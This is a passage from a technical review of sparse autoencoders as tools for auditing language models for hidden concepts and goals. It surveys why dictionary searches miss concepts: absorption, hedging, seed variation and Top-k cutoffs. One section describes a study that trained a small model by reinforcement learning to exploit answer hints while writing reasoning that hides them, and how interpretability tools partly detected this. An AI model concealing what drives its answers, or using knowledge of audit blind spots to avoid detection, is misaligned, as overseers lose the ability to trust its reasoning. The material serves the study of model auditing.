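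Artificial data avoid that ambiguity because the experimenter knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features occurred in one sample in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. They tested four SAE designs, giving each dictionary 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. Each design explained about 71% of the variance, but the Top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

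The rule that Templeton and colleagues found would predict a latent for roughly half of these features. This is close to the Top-k result but far above the others, so the rule may overestimate coverage for some designs. SAEs can also miss features that are not rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a close relative that applies its limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each one, recovered 3 out of 3,200. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good coverage. In this artificial set-up, features occur independently and there are 32 of them per dimension, whereas features in real models are correlated and nobody knows how many there are.

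### Content left in the reconstruction error

If a linear probe has succeeded where every latent failed, the auditor can look for the concept in the reconstruction error, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$. Let $w$ be the vector of the probe's weights, so that its score for an activation is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. With the SAE's decoder written out, the score splits exactly:

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot c + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

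Now let $\Delta$ stand for the average over the positive texts minus the average over the negatives. The term $w \cdot c$ is the same for every text and cancels:

$$\Delta(w \cdot h) = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \Delta(w \cdot \varepsilon).$$

The left side is the distance by which the probe separates the two groups. Each term of the sum is one latent's contribution to that distance, and the last term is the error's contribution. If the separation is 5 and the error supplies 4, the dictionary has dropped 80% of what the probe reads. If a single latent supplies 4, the search should have found it, and the auditor should recheck the ranking and the token positions. If 40 latents supply 0.1 each, the dictionary has spread the concept across them, and a search for single latents will fail even though little is missing.

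An SAE that leaves a third of the variance unexplained will leave part of almost any direction in the error, so the auditor needs a baseline for the share. The auditor can get one by repeating the calculation for a concept that has a good latent, or for probes trained on shuffled labels. The AUROC of $w \cdot \varepsilon$ alone is also useful, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap heavily. But $w$ is only one of many directions that may separate the texts. A correlated feature can tilt it, and the reconstruction may preserve the concept along a different direction.

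A new probe trained on $\hat{h}$ covers that last possibility. Smith and colleagues trained one for harmful intent. On familiar held-out texts, it scored only 0.002 below a probe on the full activations, so an auditor who tested the reconstruction only on such texts would have seen almost no loss. On the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, it scored 0.048 below, or 0.039 below when they first fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. They conclude that the SAE discards relevant information.

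### Training chance

Whether a concept gets a latent also depends on the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired up the latents of two dictionaries and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions were similar to its partner's. Between two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of latents were shared. Between two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

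Many of these unshared latents had poor explanations, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated that explanation 0.865 out of 1. The closest latent in the second dictionary was related to characters inside longer words. An auditor searching for this concept would have found it or missed it depending on the seed.

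The amount of overlap depends on the design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with Top-k SAEs, and they cite earlier work on smaller ReLU dictionaries in which over 90% of latents recurred. Longer training also increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries reduced it. An auditor can therefore repeat the search with several seeds, but five empty searches are weaker evidence than five independent tests, because the latents that were active least often were also the least likely to recur. A concept too rare for one dictionary is probably too rare for the next. A latent without a match also doesn't prove that the second dictionary lacks the concept, because that dictionary may have divided it up differently.

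### A dictionary for another version of the model

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, so auditors examining a fine-tuned model will often have one trained on the original model instead. That dictionary cannot have a latent trained for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. In *Believe it or Not* (2026), Singhal and Kumar tried to use this weakness to detect what fine-tuning had added. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints to the answers of multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The model got 98% of answers right with hints and 38% without. Singhal and Kumar then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model, expecting them to reconstruct activations badly wherever fine-tuning had added new computation.

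The reconstruction failures were concentrated in layers 20–23. Two existing latents, at layers 12 and 15, were active on every test prompt in the fine-tuned model and never in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism. But the transcoders could not separate hint reading from harmless changes in answer format, and about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints.

Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of failures was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model has a general mechanism for concealment, but the evidence is weaker than that. Format changes would probably also look alike in both conditions, and most of the measured change was not specific to hints. An auditor can use an old dictionary in this way to learn which layers changed, but needs a dictionary or probe trained on the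 new version of the model to learn what changed in them.

The dictionary's training data matters, as does the model version. Smith and colleagues first used SAEs trained on a chat model's activations as it processed web-style text rather than its own conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap between the best latents and the linear probe.

### Latents silenced by a Top-k limit

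A dictionary can also have the right latent and fail to activate it. In a Top-k SAE, a latent can drop out of the top $k$ because others overtake it, even if its own score has hardly moved. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They define a latent's *sensitivity* as

$$S_i = \Pr\big(\text{latent } i \text{ is active on a paraphrase} \,\big|\, \text{latent } i \text{ is active on the original}\big).$$

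Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, the limit on active latents. Raising $k$ from 32 to 64 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497, even though a looser limit might be expected to silence fewer latents. Changing the width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so someone choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would have picked the least reliable one.

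Their explanation is that a larger $k$ moves the cutoff down to where many latents have nearly equal scores. The lowest-scoring active latent and the highest-scoring inactive one were less than 0.01 apart in about 10% of texts at $k = 32$, and in 54% at $k = 128$. In one example, a rare latent ranked 128th, the last active place, by a margin of 0.022, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Among the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

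Huang and colleagues also tried adding a training term that penalises these changes of order. It raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to design it, and barely worsened reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. For an existing dictionary, the auditor can rank latents by their raw scores before the limit applies, which would reveal a latent for Estonia that repeatedly scores just below the cutoff.

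The study gives only a rough idea of how often this affects a real search. "Rare" here means active on 0.5–5% of inputs. Huang and colleagues excluded rarer latents from the averages, probably including most latents for a single small country. They also measured sensitivity on activations averaged over a whole text instead of on single tokens, and leave open whether the latents that drop out correspond to concepts a human would recognise.

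### Random dictionaries, and the case for discovery

So far we have assumed that the dictionary has learned something about the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested that assumption on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by comparing normal SAEs with SAEs whose training they restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder vectors. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

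| Test | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent at detecting a concept (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Precision of edits to the model's facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests cannot certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. Part of their evidence comes from the soft-frozen version, which is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a new component of length 0.6, which gives the SAE plenty of room to learn in a 2,304-dimensional space. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

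The result for single latents is harder to dismiss. Among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with almost any concept, and the best of them detected concepts as accurately as the best trained latent. An auditor should therefore count a latent with 70% accuracy as a find only if it beats the best latent from a random dictionary of the same size. An auditor who reports finding no latent should also have used a threshold above that level. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

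After their negative results, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, but kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour. They had found the question marks in their data with an SAE, and doubt they would have noticed them with probes alone without reading through the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues traced their own punctuation problem with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest.

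Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer the fullest defence. They point out that the negative results come from tasks where someone names the concept beforehand, whereas SAEs do well at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought of. In one study they cite, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines and picked out the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline. The resulting hypotheses held up statistically more often than those from topic models or prompting a language model. Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents do little harm in such work, because once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

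This is a good reason to use dictionaries when looking for a hidden goal, since a strange latent may be the first clue to it. But the safeguard Peng and colleagues describe applies only to concepts that have a latent in the dictionary. If the goal has none, the auditor has nothing to label or test.

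## When one concept is spread over several features

A search that tests latents one at a time can miss a concept that the dictionary represents. One reason is feature splitting, where several narrow latents cover the concept between them. Another is *absorption*, where the dictionary has a latent for the whole concept, but that latent doesn't activate on some instances because a more specific latent is active there and also carries the concept's direction.

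Suppose a dictionary has split "mentions of Estonia" into one latent for Estonian politics and one for Estonian sport. Each latent is active on half of the mentions and on nothing else. Its activation is higher on that half than on any negative text, but the other half ties with the negatives at zero, so its AUROC is only 0.75. An auditor who requires an AUROC of 0.9 would reject both latents, although together they identify every mention.

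### Why a sparsity penalty leads to absorption

Let the perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the model's directions for Estonia and its capital, Tallinn. Every mention of Tallinn is also a mention of Estonia, so $w_2$ never occurs without $w_1$. A text about Estonian forests has the activation $w_1$, and a text about Tallinn has $w_1 + w_2$.

If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both must be active at strength 1 on the Tallinn text, so its activations sum to 2. A single latent with the decoder direction $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the same text by being active at strength $\sqrt{2}$:

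$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}} = w_1 + w_2.$$

The reconstruction is equally good, but the sum is now $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The dictionary still needs the Estonia latent for texts about forests, but the sum is 0.59 lower on each Tallinn text if the Estonia latent is inactive there. The latent behaves this way if its encoder vector is $w_1 - w_2$, which has a dot product of 1 with $w_1$ and 0 with $w_1 + w_2$.

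Training can get there gradually. If the Tallinn latent carries a share $\delta$ of the Estonia direction, the cost of a Tallinn text is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove that the cost falls for features of any strength. A Top-k SAE has no such penalty, but absorption uses one of its $k$ places instead of two, which leaves a place for something else.

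Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the phenomenon and reproduced it with artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only alongside another (the general one), the latent for the general feature did not activate when the specific feature was present.

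Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the strength of the general feature varied, and its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength. The activation fell to zero when the general feature weakened to 0.75. In another variant, the hierarchy was imperfect because the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent still lost part of its signal, activating at 0.67 when both features were present.

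### How absorption looks in an audit

Suppose an auditor tests an Estonia latent on 1,000 sentences that mention the country, and more specific latents have absorbed 30% of them.

| Subtype | Sentences | Latent active on | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and history | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Sport | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Tallinn | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Software firms | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

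Recall is at most 70%, so even with no false positives the latent's AUROC is at most 0.85. Recall also depends on where the test sentences come from, which the overall figure doesn't show. It would be 100% if they all came from political news and zero if they all came from travel guides to Tallinn. In the second case, the auditor might report that the dictionary has no latent for Estonia.

Auditors most commonly check a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, which would not reveal this problem. Those texts would all be about Estonia, and the sentences about Tallinn would never appear because the latent's activation on them is zero. An automatic label based on the same texts would miss them too. Reading top examples measures precision, the share of the latent's activations that are correct. To measure recall, the auditor has to start from labelled instances of the concept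 and check which ones the latent fails to activate on.

Feature splitting matters more when auditing for a hidden goal than for a country. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on deception about money if the dictionary has a separate latent for financial fraud. The auditor would have to think of that subtype before testing for it.

### The first-letter experiments

The main evidence for absorption in language models comes from spelling. In *A is for Absorption* (NeurIPS 2025), Chanin and colleagues studied whether a token starts with a given letter, a property that has exact labels and that the model can be prompted to use. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word, and compared each probe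 with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's weights. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

No SAE matched the probes. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many. The best balance between precision and recall was at about 25–50 active latents per token in the first half of the network and 50–100 in the second.

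In one case, latent 6510 at layer 3 appeared to track tokens that start with S, with an F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 was active on variants of "short". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually was on S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

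Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the component of latent 1085 along the probe direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore been using the S direction inside the "short" latent, rather than something else about the word.

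To count such cases, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. A case counted as absorption if one latent's effect on the margin exceeded every other latent's by at least 1.0 and its cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, but showed no clear pattern by layer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models.

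The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out instances that several latents absorb together and instances where the main latent is only weakened. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then attention has copied the letter to the final token, so changing the original word's activations has little effect. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption. A token's first letter never changes, so every instance of "short" is also an instance of "starts with S". Few concepts that matter to an auditor form such a strict hierarchy, so their absorption rates may differ.

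### Mixed latents in narrow dictionaries

An auditor might choose a narrow dictionary to limit absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow dictionaries have a different problem, which they call *hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents for two correlated features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the second feature into the latent for the first.

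The simplest case is a dictionary with a single latent. Suppose the activation is $w_1$ with probability $p$, $w_1 + w_2$ with probability $q$, and zero otherwise. Let the latent's encoder and decoder both point along $\cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$. Leaving out bias terms, the average squared length it reconstructs is

$$p\cos^2\theta + q\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

At $\theta = 0$, where the latent represents $w_1$ alone, the slope of this expression is $2q$, which is positive, so some mixing always helps. The best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. In one of their experiments, $p$ was 0.2 and $q$ was 0.05. The formula predicts that the latent's component along $w_2$ will be 24% as large as its component along $w_1$, and in the trained SAE it was about a quarter as large. A stronger sparsity penalty did not reduce the mixing, because the mixed latent is active on exactly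 the same inputs as a pure one.

Hedging needs only a correlation between features, whereas absorption needs something close to a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for the first takes on a negative component of the second. To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with how far they moved along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the widest they tried.

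In a narrow dictionary, the Estonia direction might exist only as a small part of a latent labelled "Baltic countries". Using that latent to detect Estonia would give many false positives on text about Latvia and Lithuania. A wider dictionary may separate the countries but absorb Estonia into more specific latents. An auditor has to account for at least one of these problems at any width.

### Searching for a group of latents

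An auditor can avoid many of these misses by testing groups of latents. The usual tool is a *k-sparse probe*, a linear probe that can use only $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. They then trained a new probe on only the $k$ latents with the largest weights.

1. Label the positive texts by subtype as well as by concept, and keep the linear probe from the single-latent search as a reference.
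2. Train sparse probes with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and record F1 on held-out texts.
3. List the instances that the reference probe catches and the chosen latents miss, and calculate recall for each subtype.
4. Look for latents that are active on the missed instances and whose decoder directions have a component along the reference probe.
5. Repeat the search with dictionaries of several widths and sparsity levels.

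Chanin and colleagues count a split when giving the probe one more latent raises its F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this threshold by inspecting curves of F1 against the number of latents, in which splits gave jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. In one layer-0 dictionary, the letter L had one latent for lowercase and another for uppercase, and F1 jumped when the probe could use both. The curve for N was almost flat because one latent covered most of what the probe could find. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

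F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the Estonia example, the main latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.82. Adding a latent for Tallinn raises F1 to 0.95, and adding one for software firms raises it to 1. Under the criterion, both added latents would count as splits, although they are cases of absorption. The distinction matters little here because the auditor learns either way that the dictionary represents Estonia with several latents.

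Absorption by many small latents is harder to detect. If 30 latents had each absorbed 1% of the mentions, adding one of them would raise F1 by only 0.007. The curve would climb slowly without crossing the threshold, and an auditor who stopped at the first flat stretch would miss the other 29. In step 3, the auditor therefore examines the missed instances directly. The auditor should also repeat the search with shuffled labels to see how much F1 rises by chance.

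Changing the width can make a large difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained Top-k SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In one test, they looked for a latent that tracks the prefix "a". The table gives the recall of the best such latent in three of their SAEs, for four of the two-letter prefixes that start with "a".

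| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

An auditor who had only the dictionary with 2,048 latents would have found a latent that works perfectly for "ah" but misses most cases of "ab", "ap" and "as". That dictionary had a separate latent for each of those three prefixes, with recall between 0.78 and 0.89. The general latent was nearly complete in the narrowest dictionary, split at a middle width, and was nearly complete again in the widest.

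However, width may not be the main cause. The widest dictionary allowed 128 active latents per text, while the other two allowed only 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the narrower dictionaries, the dip disappeared. This agrees with the finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more, so an auditor should vary the number of active latents separately from the width. Absorption can also distort comparisons between layers, since a latent that does not activate on some instances looks less like its counterpart in another layer.

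### Dictionaries designed to resist absorption

Several researchers have tried to solve the problem by changing how they train the dictionary. A *Matryoshka SAE* puts its latents in order and trains nested groups of them to each reconstruct the activation alone. The smallest group might contain the first few hundred latents, the next group the first few thousand, and so on. A small group cannot include a latent for every Estonian town, so it needs a general Estonia latent that is active on all of them.

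C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, keeps an ordinary SAE and adds a penalty calculated over a batch of texts. For pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations and adds the two together. Suppose ten texts mention Estonia and two of those mention Tallinn. Without absorption, each latent has an activation of 1 on every text that mentions its concept, and the penalty is $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58$. With full absorption, the Estonia latent is active on only eight texts and the Tallinn latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ on the other two, which gives $\sqrt{8} + \sqrt{4} \approx 4.83$. Absorption therefore raises this penalty, although it lowers the ordinary sum of activations from 12 to 10.83.

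The penalty does not remove absorption completely. In this example, the penalty is lowest when the Tallinn latent still carries a third of the Estonia direction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a condition, which they found held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

They also compared four designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token. These included BatchTopK, the ordinary design, and OrtSAE, which penalises latents for having similar decoder directions. The last column shows how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activations. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 is as bad as setting the activations to zero.

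| Design | Absorption rate | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |

These are averages over five training runs. Jin and colleagues favour C²R because it reduces absorption without harming reconstruction, but its advantage over OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. For an auditor worried about missing a concept, the Matryoshka SAE looks better, since it removes about four-fifths of the absorption and lowers the output score by 0.0024. But the comparison does not measure hedging, and *Feature Hedging* shows that Matryoshka SAEs hedge more because their inner groups are in effect very narrow dictionaries. Adjusting how much each group counts in training improves the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither.

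*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can be active only when the parent is, so it cannot take the parent's place. During training, the method periodically moves unused latents to parents that reconstruct badly. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. Their main drawback is that many latents are never active, which reduces how many concepts a dictionary of a given size can cover.

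All these designs require training a new dictionary, and an outside auditor may lack the access or computing power to do that. The absorption scores also come from spelling tasks. A design that keeps "starts with S" intact may also keep a hidden goal intact, but nobody has shown this.

### Whether there is a correct set of features

Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault in the dictionary or a sign of real structure in the model. Jin and colleagues consider it a fault because narrow latents for algebra and geometry can hide the broader concept of mathematics that the model uses, and because they take up room that could go to other concepts. Chanin and colleagues think a clean split, such as one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase, can be just as useful as a single latent, though they regard absorption as a serious problem.

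A more radical view is that dictionaries do not converge on a single correct list of basic features as they improve. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where "canonical units" are the features on such a list. In related work, several of the same researchers trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another. According to Chanin and colleagues, the new SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If latents can always be broken down or merged like this, the absence of a latent for Estonia is a fact about one of many possible dictionaries.

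Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a correct list of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of the model's basic features, called atoms, and that the atoms' directions do not overlap too much. They prove that if the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents per input. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms will still recover the most common ones if it has the right sparsity.

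In this theory, splitting is a stage a dictionary passes through as it grows. One example has three atoms, for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one latent, the dictionary learns a mixture that is active on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent covers pets in general. With room for three, it can have one for each atom. The hierarchy is real, and the general latent is missing only because the dictionary is too small or too sparse.

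Their experiments give this some support. About 70% of the decoder directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Between 26% and 59% had a match in a dictionary trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard method that does not use sparsity. On three sets of nested categories (prefixes, places and species), the best latents for both broad and narrow categories were on average in the two widest dictionaries.

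The theory has weaknesses for an auditor. It has so far passed its tests only on embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next step. They also use the latents of their widest dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms when they describe how narrower dictionaries mix them, so the widest dictionary looks cleanly separated partly because of this choice.

The proof for hierarchies also assumes that a specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, in which case absorption causes reconstruction error. Suppose a text activates Tallinn at strength 2 and Estonia at strength 1. A latent that writes both directions equally would write too much of Estonia, and the Estonia latent cannot subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative. If the general feature is always at least as strong as the specific one, absorption does not cause this error.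 Nobody knows which case is more common in language models.

The sparsity condition makes the theory hard to refute on a real model, because nobody knows the true $K$. The BatchTopK dictionaries that Jin and colleagues tested had 65,536 latents and still absorbed 19% of instances, but a supporter of the theory could reply that 100 active latents per token are too few.

Evidence for hierarchies also depends on how researchers identify them. Peng and colleagues used correlated activations to find 114,762 pairs of broad and narrow latents in one dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Cao and colleagues point out that two latents can be active together without being related. They found a latent for words about time that was faintly active on the names of US political parties, so by the usual test a latent for those names counted as a narrower version of it. They therefore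 train a probe for the narrower concept and check that both latents' decoder directions point towards it. An auditor assembling a group of latents for Estonia should make the same check, because otherwise the group may include latents that are merely active on the same texts.

If a search finds only fragments of a concept, the theory suggests training a wider dictionary with more active latents on the same layer. If a general latent appears and has high recall on every subtype, the gap was in the earlier dictionary. If none appears, the new dictionary may still be too small.

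## Deciding that two features are the same feature

An auditor who has found an Estonia latent at layer 2 of GPT-2 small may want to report that the feature "persists" to layer 8 or "disappears" at layer 5. Each layer's dictionary has its own numbering, so latent 20513 at layer 2 has no connection with latent 20513 at layer 3. The auditor has to choose a measure of how alike two latents are, a rule for pairing them, a threshold above which a pair counts as the same feature, and a set of texts to test them on. Changing any of these can change the result from "persists" to "disappears", even though the model is the same. The same problem arises when comparing two dictionaries for one layer that differ in width or random seed.

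### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures for latents $j$ and $k$ from dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, they are

$$s_{\text{dec}} = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\lVert d_j\rVert\,\lVert d_k\rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{act}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}, \qquad s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}},$$

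$$\text{where}\quad e_j = F(h - z_j d_j) - F(h).$$

*Decoder cosine*, $s_{\text{dec}}$, is 1 if the two latents' decoder vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An auditor can calculate it from the dictionaries without running the model. *Activation similarity*, $s_{\text{act}}$, is 1 if the latents' activations are proportional on every token and 0 if they are never active together. *Causal similarity*, $s_{\text{caus}}$, compares how the output changes when the auditor removes each latent. $F$ is the rest of the model, which turns the activation $h$ into scores for the next token, and $e_j$ is the change in those scores when latent $j$'s contribution is removed.

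Pearson correlation is a common variant of activation similarity that first subtracts each latent's average activation. Balcells and colleagues used it, and counted a feature as passed through to the next layer if the correlation was at least 0.95. The subtraction matters for latents that are often active. For example, two unrelated latents that are each active at strength 1 on a random half of tokens have an activation similarity of 0.5 but a correlation of zero. The two measures are nearly equal for latents active on 1% of tokens or fewer, which includes most latents for a small country.

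### How the measures come apart

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity do not constrain each other. Either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly. Both of their examples are easy to restate with Estonia as the concept.

Suppose the model represents Estonia along a single direction $w$, weakly in passing mentions and strongly in articles about the country. A dictionary could have one latent that is active when the strength is at most 2 and another when it is above 2, both writing along $w$. Exactly one of them is active on each mention, so the reconstruction is perfect. The two latents have a decoder cosine of 1 but an activation similarity of 0.

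Suppose every mention of Estonia activates two perpendicular directions, $w_1$ and $w_2$, at equal strength. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, the latents are always active together. Their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

If two dictionaries each contained one of these pairs, an auditor could compare a latent from one with its partner from the other and get a perfect score or a zero, depending on the measure. Neither measure is clearly right. The weak and strong latents look like parts of one feature, but only decoder cosine suggests this. The latents for $w_1$ and $w_2$ may be two features that happen to occur together, and activation similarity cannot distinguish them on these texts.

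Causal similarity does not settle whether two latents represent the same feature either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, when the rest of the model acts linearly, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two latents' effects on the output. It is therefore zero for the weak and strong latents, although removing either could have the same kind of effect on the texts where it is active. The later layers can also change the angle between directions. For example, two latents that write along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, have a decoder cosine of 0.98. If the later layers respond only to $v$, removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

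### Rules for pairing latents

After choosing a measure, the auditor needs a rule for pairing latents across the two dictionaries. *Nearest-neighbour* matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other. Several latents may share a partner, and the result can depend on which dictionary the auditor starts from. *One-to-one assignment* gives every latent a different partner, using the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm is the standard way to find this pairing.

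These two rules often agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applied both to SAEs trained from different random seeds. Of the latents matched by either rule, 97.8% were matched by both. This suggests that the choice of rule matters little for dictionaries of similar design, where well-matched latents are usually each other's nearest neighbours. But neither rule can show that one latent in one dictionary corresponds to four in another.

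*Optimal transport* can. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation, $\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]$, with decoder directions scaled to length one. Let $a_j$ be the weights in one dictionary and $b_k$ those in the other. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers $P_{jk}$ that says how much of latent $j$'s weight goes to latent $k$. The best plan solves

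$$\min_P \sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\cdot 2\,(1 - s_{\text{act}}(j,k)) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k.$$

The cost of moving weight between two latents ranges from 0 if their activation patterns are identical to 2 if they are never active together. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a small penalty that spreads the weight out, which makes the plan unique and lets them compute confidence intervals for it.

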